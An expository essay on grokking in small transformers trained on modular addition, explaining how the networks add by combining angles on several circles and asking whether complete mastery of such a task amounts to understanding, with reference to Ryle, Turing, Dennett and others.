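# Whether a Neural Network That Solves Every Instance of a Task Understands It

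## The question and the network that raises it

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small neural networks that learned arithmetic in an odd order. Each network was trained on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division. It soon gave the right answer for every entry it had seen but did no better than chance on the others, and nothing seemed to change for a very long period of further training. Then its accuracy on the unseen entries rose to nearly 100%. Other researchers have since trained similar networks until they answered every problem in the table correctly, and have examined the internals of some of them to see how they compute.

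These networks bear on the old question of whether getting every answer right amounts to understanding, or whether the answers must also be produced in the right way. With a schoolchild or a chatbot, this question tends to get mixed up with whether they would fail on a problem nobody has thought to ask. If the task is a table with a few thousand entries, we can settle the second question by testing every entry.

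### How such a network learns

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number, called the *modulus*. Hours on a clock work in a similar way, so three hours after eleven is two o'clock. Modulo 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113. An *instance* of the task is one input together with its correct answer, such as 55 and 71 with the answer 13.

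A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its output falls from the right answer (the *loss*), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes a procedure for addition into the network. Power and colleagues used transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but tiny ones, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. They entered each of the 97 numbers in a table modulo 97 as a separate arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 55 as one more than 54, or as a number at all.

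To find out whether a network has learned more than its examples, researchers split the instances into *training examples*, which they use to adjust the weights, and *held-out examples*, which they use only for testing. A network *generalises* if it does well on the held-out examples. It has only *memorised* if it fits the training examples by storing associations that do not extend to other instances. Both can produce the same training score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a network trained on the sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, all modulo 5. The network could fit these equally well by storing them or by learning the rule, but only the rule would also give it the rest of the table, including 2 + 4.

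The most dramatic run that Power and colleagues reported was on division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. This delay grew quickly as the researchers cut the training data. On another table, for composing permutations of five objects, the network needed 40 to 50% more time for each 1% of the data they removed, when it trained on 25 to 30% of the entries. Final accuracy still stayed at 100% across a range of training-set sizes.

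On some tables, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks failed to generalise in the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had in effect memorised their training data. Such a network answers at least 95% of the table correctly without having found any pattern in it, so a high score alone does not prove insight.

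*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, helped more than any other ingredient of training they tried. On the permutation table, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) speculate that the penalty for memorising grows with the number of examples, while the penalty for a rule stays the same, so past some point weight decay favours the rule. Weight decay cannot be strictly necessary, since the division run above did not use it. But the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition never generalised late without weight decay or some similar restraint.

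### The word "grokking"

The discovery was an accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a member of the team at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and automatic tests then showed that the network had become accurate on examples it had never seen. The team called the effect *grokking*, after a verb Robert Heinlein invented for his science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, which means to understand something "so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the process being observed".

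So the technical term implies an answer to the philosophical question, but it is not evidence for that answer. The Quanta Magazine article slips from the term to the answer when it describes the network as seeming to develop an understanding of the problem. The team chose the name for the shape of a learning curve, before anyone had worked out how the networks compute their answers, and researchers who define the term leave understanding out of it. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, define grokking as delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples, stays near chance on held-out inputs for a long period, and then generalises abruptly. They list reports of it in deep networks, in models that are not neural networks, and in the pretraining of large language models. The original effect is also easy to reproduce,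 and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) does so on addition modulo 97, again with half the pairs used for training.

Grokking by definition involves a delay, but the delay has little to do with what the network can do in the end. Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the table they used for training. With 30 to 50% of it, their networks grokked. With 60% or more, the networks generalised straight away, so they didn't grok, but they ended up adding by the same general method. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise reports that larger training fractions remove the delay. Grokking is therefore not the same as deep understanding. If it were, showing a network more examples would take that understanding away, which is implausible.

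### Checking every instance

The network at the centre of the discussion adds two numbers modulo 113. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, so the task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 instances. Nanda and colleagues reduced the design to a single layer, trained it on 30% of the instances (about 3,830), and tested it on all of the remaining 8,939 or so. Accuracy on the test instances rose sharply after around 10,000 passes through the training examples. Training such a network takes little computing power. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a run of 40,000 passes on the same task that finished in 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

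Nobody could test every sum in ordinary addition. Even five-digit numbers make about ten billion pairs, so an examiner has to test a sample and trust that it is representative. In addition modulo 113, an examiner can test every pair the network can take as input, because it has input symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112 and the equals sign. It can answer only with one of those 113 numbers. A system has *complete mastery* of a task when it gives the right answer on every instance in the task's domain. Anyone who denies that a network with complete mastery understands modular addition therefore needs a reason other than that it might get an untested sum wrong.

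Papers are often imprecise about whether a network has mastered a task completely or only come close. Nanda and colleagues write in their main text that test accuracy rose to "near 100%". In an appendix, they report accuracy above 99.95% for most of the variants they trained, which would allow up to four wrong answers among 8,939. Another of their tables lists 100% for several one-layer variants, but that could be rounding, since a network with one error in 12,769 scores 99.992%.

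Their loss figures settle the matter, though the paper does not draw the conclusion. The loss on one instance is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and the reported loss is the average over instances. If the network gets an instance wrong, some other answer has at least as much probability as the right one. Then $p$ is at most one half, and that instance alone adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total. Even spread over the whole table, a single mistake would push the average up to at least

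$$\frac{\ln 2}{12{,}769} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The main network's test loss is $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, more than two hundred times smaller, and four other networks of the same design have slightly lower losses. So none of the five made any mistakes on the held-out instances, and they had reached 100% accuracy on the training examples long before. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) reports 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets for five networks of this design, each trained on 30% of the same 12,769 instances.

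Not every network gets the whole table right. The two-layer networks that Nanda and colleagues trained averaged 99.6% over the table. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks passed 99% at six other moduli but fell short at modulus 61, perhaps because a table that small left too few training examples. Published collections of perfect networks may also partly reflect selection. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a study of addition modulo 59, most runs reached 100% on the held-out pairs, and the researchers dropped the rest. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which also used modulus 59, the researchers chose a long training run so that their networks would reach 100% on all possible pairs, helped by a training set that covered 80% of the table.

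A network can also lose its mastery of a task. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) kept training networks on addition modulo 113 after they had generalised, and in many runs accuracy collapsed, at one setting to as little as 16%. They corrected a numerical error in the loss calculation in five runs, which avoided such a collapse and finished at 100%. Complete mastery is therefore a property of a network with its weights frozen at a particular moment, and the question is whether that frozen network understands the task.

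### Two questions and several kinds of understanding

Is complete mastery of a task *sufficient* for understanding it? If so, anything that gives all 12,769 right answers understands addition modulo 113, even a lookup table, which stores every answer and computes none. Is a particular internal organisation *necessary* for understanding? *Internal organisation* here means what a network's parts represent and how they combine to produce an answer. The networks that researchers have taken apart, for instance, add by turning numbers into angles on circles.

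People often confuse the question of whether mastering a task is enough for understanding it with the question of whether understanding requires a particular internal organisation, but an answer to one does not always settle the other. Someone who thinks mastery is enough has to deny that understanding requires any organisation beyond what mastery itself demands. But someone could deny that any further organisation is necessary and still think mastery is not enough, because the network can do so little else. It cannot explain a sum, correct somebody's error, answer what would change if the modulus were 114, or apply its skill to a new task. This objection is still about performance. It asks for *wide* performance, which includes all of those abilities, while the network offers only *narrow* performance, the answers to the task's own instances. Someone who thinks the right organisation is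 necessary may also think it is not enough.

Much also depends on what "understanding" means. Understanding how to do something is a practical ability, and a person who adds modulo 113 without error has it. Understanding why something is so means grasping the reasons for it, for example why 55 + 71 comes out as 13, or why the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Understanding a rule or concept, such as modular addition, means grasping the rule or concept itself rather than a set of sums that happen to agree with it. A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. A child may know how to do long division without knowing why the method works, and a chess player can grasp the rule for castling without knowing why the game has it.

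The network's answers bear most directly on understanding how. They can reveal almost nothing about understanding why, because the network can only output one of 113 numbers and so could not give a reason even if something inside it amounted to having one. It is much less clear whether complete mastery shows a grasp of the rule.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer another way to divide understanding. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds by what is connected. *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of a single thing or property, and *state-of-the-world understanding* connects things and properties in particular facts. *Principled understanding* arises when a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact *circuit*, a set of components that together carry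 out one computation, which connects those facts.

None of the kinds of understanding just described has experience in its definition, so one can ask whether the network has them without deciding whether it is conscious. Some may hold that nothing understands unless it has experiences, and they will want the question of consciousness answered first.

The original question has four main answers. The first is that performance is enough, so a system that reliably gives the right answers understands, however it produces them. The second is that internal organisation also matters, so right answers count only if the system reaches them by representing and using the structure of the task. The third is stricter and holds that a system could meet both conditions and still not understand, because understanding requires something more. The fourth is that understanding comes in kinds or degrees, and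 the network may have one kind, or a small amount, without the rest.

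## How the trained network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from the trained weights of the one-layer network to find out how it adds modulo 113. They concluded that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, which they call the *Fourier multiplication algorithm*. Other networks use different methods, and later researchers have revised parts of this analysis. But when Nanda and colleagues trained networks on this task with weight decay, every one that generalised used some version of the algorithm.

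### Adding with angles

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding 55 and 71 then means turning from zero by the angle of 55, about 175.2 degrees, and then by the angle of 71, about 226.2 degrees. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. Because a full turn returns to the same point, the count starts again from zero after 112.

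The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with *frequency* $k$, each number sits $k/113$ of a turn further round than the number before it. The number $n$ therefore sits at the angle $w_k n$ (in radians), where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

There are 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency's circle holds the same 113 numbers in a different order.

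The network first looks up each input number in a small table, which has one entry for each number from 0 to 112. Each entry holds 128 values that encode the number's coordinates on each circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The table has no entries for pairs of numbers, so the later layers must combine the two inputs.

Next come an attention layer and a middle layer. *Attention* is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, and here it brings the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ together at the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The middle layer has 512 *neurons*, each of which adds up its inputs with certain weights and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if not. Between them, these two layers compute the coordinates of the sum. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers on a circle, their sum sits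 at the angle $\alpha + \beta$, and two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For 55 and 71 on the circle with $k = 1$, the first identity gives $(-0.997)(-0.692) - (0.083)(-0.722) \approx 0.750$, which is the cosine of the angle for 13.

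The identities require products of $a$'s coordinates with $b$'s, and a network built mostly out of weighted sums has few places to multiply two inputs together, one of which is attention. Each of the four attention *heads* takes a weighted average of what it reads from $a$ and from $b$, and the weights themselves rise and fall as waves in $a$ and $b$. Multiplying one wave by another gives the kind of product the identities require. Two of the heads do this, each at a single frequency. The other two only amplify the coordinates, and Nanda and colleagues speculate that they do so because weight decay keeps the stored values small.

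Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \sum_k \big[\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)\big]$$

The second form is easy for the network to compute because it already has the coordinates of $a+b$, and $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each candidate $c$, so they can serve as weights. To turn the 113 scores into probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

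Every cosine in the sum equals 1 for the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then zero or a multiple of 113, and is below 1 for any wrong answer. A single circle would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores about 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to 1. With $k = 14$ alone, 14 scores much lower, but 5 and 21 score about 0.998.

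Using several circles solves this, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The table shows the sums for 55 + 71 with the network's five frequencies weighted equally. It includes 29, which ties with 110 for the highest sum among the wrong answers.

| Frequency $k$ | 13 (right) | 14 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
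| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The right answer now leads the next-best answer by 2.41, about 1,500 times the margin that one circle gives. The trained network does not weight its circles equally, since 42 and 52 count for roughly one and a half times as much as the others, but the principle is the same.

### How good the evidence is

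It is easy to see a tidy algorithm in a mass of numbers when none is there, so this one needs checking. Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence for it, some stronger than others.

Nanda and colleagues first found waves in almost every part of the network they examined. The stored values for the input numbers have sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers make substantial use of only five. When they broke the scores for the whole table down into waves, only 20 of the 12,769 possible components were significant in size. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The network is probably using the waves for something, but their presence alone does not show that it adds angles.

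The second line of evidence is how well the formulas fit the network. For each key frequency, Nanda and colleagues took the two combinations of neurons that the output layer reads and compared them with $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A single term of this form accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation across inputs. A weighted sum of the five $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

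They then looked at single neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behave very nearly as the identities require. A formula with products of at most two sines or cosines, all at one frequency, explains over 85% of the variation in each. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for $k = 14$ feed the output layer almost nothing except the sine and cosine at that frequency.

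The evidence so far measures fit, and a formula can fit a component that the network hardly relies on. *Ablation* tests this reliance directly by removing or blanking part of a network and measuring how its performance changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$, so the ablated network did worse than guessing. When they instead deleted all frequencies except the key ones from the scores, the loss fell by 70%.

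This drop in loss means that the network became more confident in its answers, which were already all correct. It also implies that the 5% of variation in the scores that the formula leaves unexplained is mostly noise. If that remainder were a second method that the researchers had missed, deleting it should have raised the loss.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, passed the same tests. Each used three or four key frequencies, and no two used the same set. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Networks that share a method and give identical answers can therefore differ in the details of how they work.

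### The method comes before the answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network adds, they looked for the same method in copies saved earlier in training, using two measures. The *restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the circles alone. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies from the scores. It measures how well the network can still do on those examples without the circles, which early in training means by memorisation.

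The network memorises the training examples during its first 1,400 passes through them. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is not using the circles. The restricted loss stays high.

From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the loss stays flat on both training and held-out examples, but the excluded loss rises, which means the network is coming to depend on the circles even for examples it had already memorised. The restricted loss starts to fall, and the weights shrink. Nanda and colleagues call this phase *circuit formation*.

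*Cleanup* follows, from about 9,400 to 14,000 passes. The weights shrink sharply as the network removes what it had memorised, and the loss on held-out examples suddenly drops only in this phase.

The general method was therefore largely in place before the answers improved. Its effect was hidden because the network adds up all the contributions to each candidate answer's score. On a pair the network had never seen, the circles raised the right answer's score, but leftovers from memorisation added large scores for wrong answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five key frequencies from a half-trained network, its accuracy rose. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found the same sequence in a randomly chosen run. By step 1,500 the circles contributed more to the right answer's score than memorisation did, but the held-out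 loss did not start to fall until step 3,500. They caution that their measure tends to overstate the general method's contribution while both methods are present.

This finding has two limits. The researchers knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had the finished network, so nobody could have used these measures at 5,000 passes to predict what would happen later. The restricted loss also kept falling during cleanup, so the evidence supports "largely in place" but nothing stronger.

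Still, the network's internal organisation changed for 8,000 passes before an examiner who saw only its answers would have noticed anything. This is awkward for simple versions of both views of understanding. If understanding means giving right answers, the network came to understand modular addition rather suddenly, when the method behind the answers was already mostly built. If it means having the right organisation, the network already had a good part of it at 9,000 passes, while still getting most unseen sums wrong. Someone who holds the second view will probably want to add that the organisation must also control the answers.

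### Why training reaches the general method

Training never uses the held-out examples, so better answers on them cannot explain why training leads the network to the general method. Memorisation already answers every training example correctly, so the two methods must differ in some other way that affects training.

Varma and colleagues attribute the difference to efficiency. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by raising the score of the right answer relative to the others. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large scores from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training examples, training with weight decay will gradually strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other. On this account, late generalisation requires a circuit that memorises and a circuit that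 generalises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but learned more slowly.

Varma and colleagues showed that these ingredients are enough by building a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables. One held the right answer to every example, and the other held right answers to the training examples and wrong answers to the rest. They stipulated that the first table was more efficient and grew more slowly. The simulation reproduced the long plateau and late drop in the held-out loss. When they made the first table the less efficient one, it never took over, and when the two grew at the same speed, there was no delay. Since neither table computes anything, the shape of the learning curve cannot show that a network has found a rule. Showing that requires looking inside the network, as Nanda and colleagues did.

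In a real network, nobody chooses how large the weights must be for each method. Varma and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, expected memorisation, but not the general method, to need larger weights as the number of examples grows. They tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and others on large parts of the addition table, so that they would rely almost entirely on the general method. With more examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, and the generalising ones did not.

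If that is right, there should be a critical number of examples below which memorisation is the more efficient method, and a network that has learned to add should switch from the general method to memorisation if its training data shrinks past that point. Varma and colleagues found this effect, which they call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the whole table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. With few enough examples, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, although the networks still got every remaining training example right. The drop came at about the same number of examples whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted. Networks that kept around 800 to 1,000 examples, or 6 to 8% of the table, ended up with an accuracy of about 70%.

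The smaller set contained no new examples. The networks already answered every example in it correctly, and the general method would have kept working. They lost that method because, with fewer examples, it no longer required smaller weights than memorizing the answers. A person who understood addition could forget it too, but would be very unlikely to do so because they were given fewer sums.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network trained from scratch near the critical size might stop improving partway to full accuracy, which they call *semi-grokking*. This was much harder to find. Of 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended in this state, and accuracy in one of these settled at 83%. In another run, accuracy stayed around 55% for ten million passes and then rose to 100%. A semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy,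 more than twice as many as an ungrokking one, and Varma and colleagues concede that the idea of a single critical size is too simple.

An earlier result does not fit easily with the efficiency account. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained at modulus 53 never generalised with the weight decay they had used for modulus 113, but did so with five times as much. They suggest that a table this small is easy to memorise, so it takes stronger weight decay to make the network favour the general solution. On the efficiency account, however, the strength of the weight decay should affect how long the change takes and not whether it happens, so the networks with weaker decay would only have needed more time.

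Efficiency also does not explain why the general method takes longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an answer for a simpler network with one hidden layer. Early in training, such a network behaves much like a *kernel method*, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of how similar a new input is to the training examples. But the numbers enter the network as arbitrary symbols, so at the start 55 is no more similar to 54 than to 7. They prove that a predictor of this kind can fit the training examples, but cannot generalise on modular addition unless it sees at least a fixed share of all the instances, however large the modulus. Later in training, the network changes its internal features. If its weights stay small, it can then generalise from a share of the instances that shrinks as the modulus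 grows. In their experiments, the features hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data.

The biggest gap in the efficiency account, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it. They guessed that something else in training has a similar effect. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding can stop a network from learning before it groks. Once a network gets all its training examples right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to multiply all its scores by a constant, which makes the scores grow without changing any answers. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that the computer rounds the contribution of all the other candidates to zero. (In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves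 1 unchanged.) The calculated loss on that example is then exactly zero, the correction towards the right answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

So some networks that seemed unable to generalise without weight decay may have failed only because of rounding errors. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential that turns scores into probabilities with a function that grows more slowly. Without weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 had previously stayed at chance, but with the new function they generalised late in training. Their weights grew substantially as they did so, which means grokking does not require weights to shrink.

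The researchers also changed the training procedure to discard the part of each update that only rescales the weights. This removed the delay, and a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within 400 steps. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and limiting this rescaling. These two problems probably explain much of the delay, and why grokking so often fails without weight decay. They do not obviously explain ungrokking, where networks that had already learned the general method lost it when their training data shrank. The relative efficiency of the two methods still seems the best explanation for that.

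Work from 2026 has mostly tried to predict the length of the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as a race between memorisation and generalisation, and studies whether the time each takes predicts the size at which networks begin to grok. The network's design also matters. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks learned modular tasks sooner when their internal vectors had to stay on a sphere.

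*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) is closest to the work of Varma and colleagues. It ties the delay to how much larger the weights are in the memorising solution than in the general one. The relationship held for addition and multiplication, and all 20 multiplication runs grokked. In *sparse parity*, the network must tell whether a few chosen digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. The theory predicted no delay on this task without such a gap in weights, and none appeared. But Prieto and colleagues saw late generalisation on sparse parity with a different network and no weight decay. The delay therefore depends on how researchers train the network as well as on the task.

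## Accounts on which performance is enough

Researchers learned how the network adds by examining its weights. On one family of views, they didn't need to do this to find out whether it understands addition, because to understand something is to be able to do certain things, and we can find out what a network does by running it. But the best-known defenders of these views require much more than right answers, so a network that never gets a sum wrong wouldn't necessarily count as understanding addition.

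### Understanding as a skill

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the idea that an intelligent action is the outward effect of a hidden act of thinking. On this view, a chef's cooking is intelligent because he first recites a recipe to himself and then follows it. Ryle's main objection is that choosing a suitable recipe is itself something a chef can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act to guide it, that choice would need one too, and so on without end, so the chef could never start. Some acts must therefore be intelligent because of the way a person carries them out.

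Ryle puts *knowing how* to do things before knowledge of facts. People reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and a boy can pick up chess by watching which moves other players accept, without hearing or stating a rule. Ryle treats understanding as part of knowing how. To follow what a chess player is doing, a spectator needs some of the competence that playing requires. *What you know when you know how someone behaves* points out that Ryle rejects two rival views of how we interpret other minds, which correspond closely to the modern ideas that we apply a theory of them or simulate them in our own.

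For Ryle, a skill is a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Brittleness is also a disposition. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever hits it, because it would shatter if someone did. Unlike brittleness, which shows in only one way, a skill can show in indefinitely many ways. For example, a boy who knows how to play chess makes legal moves, avoids illegal ones, protests when his opponent cheats, and can teach a beginner by example.

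Ryle's account helps the network in one respect, since it does not require a performer to be able to state the rule it follows. But it does require more than correct performance. Ryle observes that we do not call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps good time and the seal performs flawlessly. A skilled performer also applies the standards that the performance meets, for instance by catching slips and building on successes. Ryle imagines two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. He holds that the difference between them lies in what else each boy would do, such as whether he would notice a mistake, and not in a hidden process.

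By this test, the frozen network looks a lot like the seal. Ryle thinks that in intelligent practice each attempt changes the ones that follow, whereas the network's thousandth answer is unaffected by the 999 before it. The network did change during training, but a training program measured the errors and adjusted the weights. The network also shows no sign of catching slips. When Nanda and colleagues removed its key frequencies, it did worse than guessing, so it favoured wrong answers on at least some sums. A system that registered the damage could have spread its probability evenly across the possible answers.

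A disposition to catch slips concerns what a performer would do if it slipped, so even a flawless performer can have one, just as a glass that nobody has hit can be fragile. The ablation gives some idea of what the network would do if it slipped.

Someone who follows Ryle closely might therefore refuse to say that the network even knows how to add. I think most people use "know how" less strictly, to mean being able to do something reliably, and the network can reliably do every addition modulo 113.

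### The oral examination

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of the game, without the human competitor, in oral examinations (*viva voce*) to find out whether a candidate "really understands something" or has learnt it by heart.

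Turing imagines such an examination for a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this way as an "easy contrivance". He thinks that label better suits something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet.

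Turing also argues that Jefferson's objection would require each of us to doubt that anyone else thinks. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. In practice, he says, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Daniel Dennett gave a reason for this convention. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or we can assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People routinely predict a chess computer's moves this way, by asking what the best move would be, although hardly anyone could trace its circuits.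 Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the thing really does have beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

These ideas support a common argument that if a machine performs as well as a person and we still insist on looking inside it, we are holding it to a standard we never apply to one another. We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do. Teachers, for example, usually judge their pupils' understanding reasonably well without inspecting their brains. Turing noticed a related bias, that people tend to be unimpressed when they hear how a machine does something because any mechanical method strikes them as "rather base". Hearing about cosines may make someone think less of the network, but a description of neurons firing in a child's brain might sound no better.

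I find this argument persuasive against a blanket refusal to credit machines with understanding, but it doesn't show that performance is all there is to understanding. Doctors diagnose infections from fevers even though a fever is not an infection. Perhaps we can judge people's understanding by their performance only because, in people, good performance usually comes with something else. Ned Block objects that a machine could pass such an examination without that something else, by retrieving stored replies.

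Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why the same performance can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. A person who explains a subject well can usually also make predictions about it, diagnose faults and say what would happen if things were different. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models produce their answers through many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, so success at one of these tasks is much weaker evidence of ability at the others. If so, asking for more evidence from a machine need not be a double standard. The modular-addition network is an extreme case, because it gets all 12,769 sums right but cannot explain what the modulus does, as a child with the same score almost certainly could.

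Queloz and Beckmann criticise "indifferentists", their name for people who say that if a model's outputs are what we want, we need not worry about how it produces them. Their counterexample is a doctor who asks a model about an unusual case. She can't use the model's record on similar cases to decide whether to trust it, because which cases count as similar depends on the disease she is asking about.

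This is a good objection in medicine, but it doesn't apply here because no untested sums remain. Someone who only wants sums modulo 113 and keeps the weights frozen can reasonably ignore the network's method.

It is also doubtful that Turing's examination or Dennett's stance supports crediting this network with understanding. An oral examiner asks follow-up questions that build on the candidate's last reply and raise topics the candidate did not expect. The network can take only 12,769 questions, all of the same form, and it retains nothing from one to the next. It answers all of them correctly, but it can't take an oral examination. This doesn't prove that it fails to understand. Turing concedes that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, so although passing his test would be evidence of thought, failing it would show rather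 little.

Dennett's intentional stance adds nothing to our predictions of the network. We can predict its answer to 55 + 71 by assuming that it adds modulo 113, and we get the same prediction if we also assume that it believes the sum is 13 and wants to give the right answer. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett uses arithmetic as an example of what he calls *competence without comprehension*. A computing machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. But he also thinks comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees, so he could allow that the network has one of those competences.

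### Which performances count

The network solves every instance of its task, so whether a performance account credits it with understanding depends on how much the account requires beyond that task. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) requires a lot. He identifies mathematical understanding with the abilities that let someone reason successfully. If you say that a student understands complex analysis and someone asks what you mean, you will probably describe the problems she can solve and the theorems she can apply. Similarly, understanding the concept of a *group* (a basic structure in algebra) involves being able to state the definition, recognise and produce examples, tell different types of group apart, and apply theorems about them. Which abilities count is vague and depends on the context, but Avigad thinks that our ordinary talk of concepts is vague in the same way.

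Avigad says a theory of mathematical understanding can set aside whether a brain, a computer program or a neural network implements the relevant abilities. But he is not a strict behaviourist. He thinks some abilities are built from others, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits and keeping track of place value. He also places his account closer to those that explain behaviour by mental representations than to those that only describe it.

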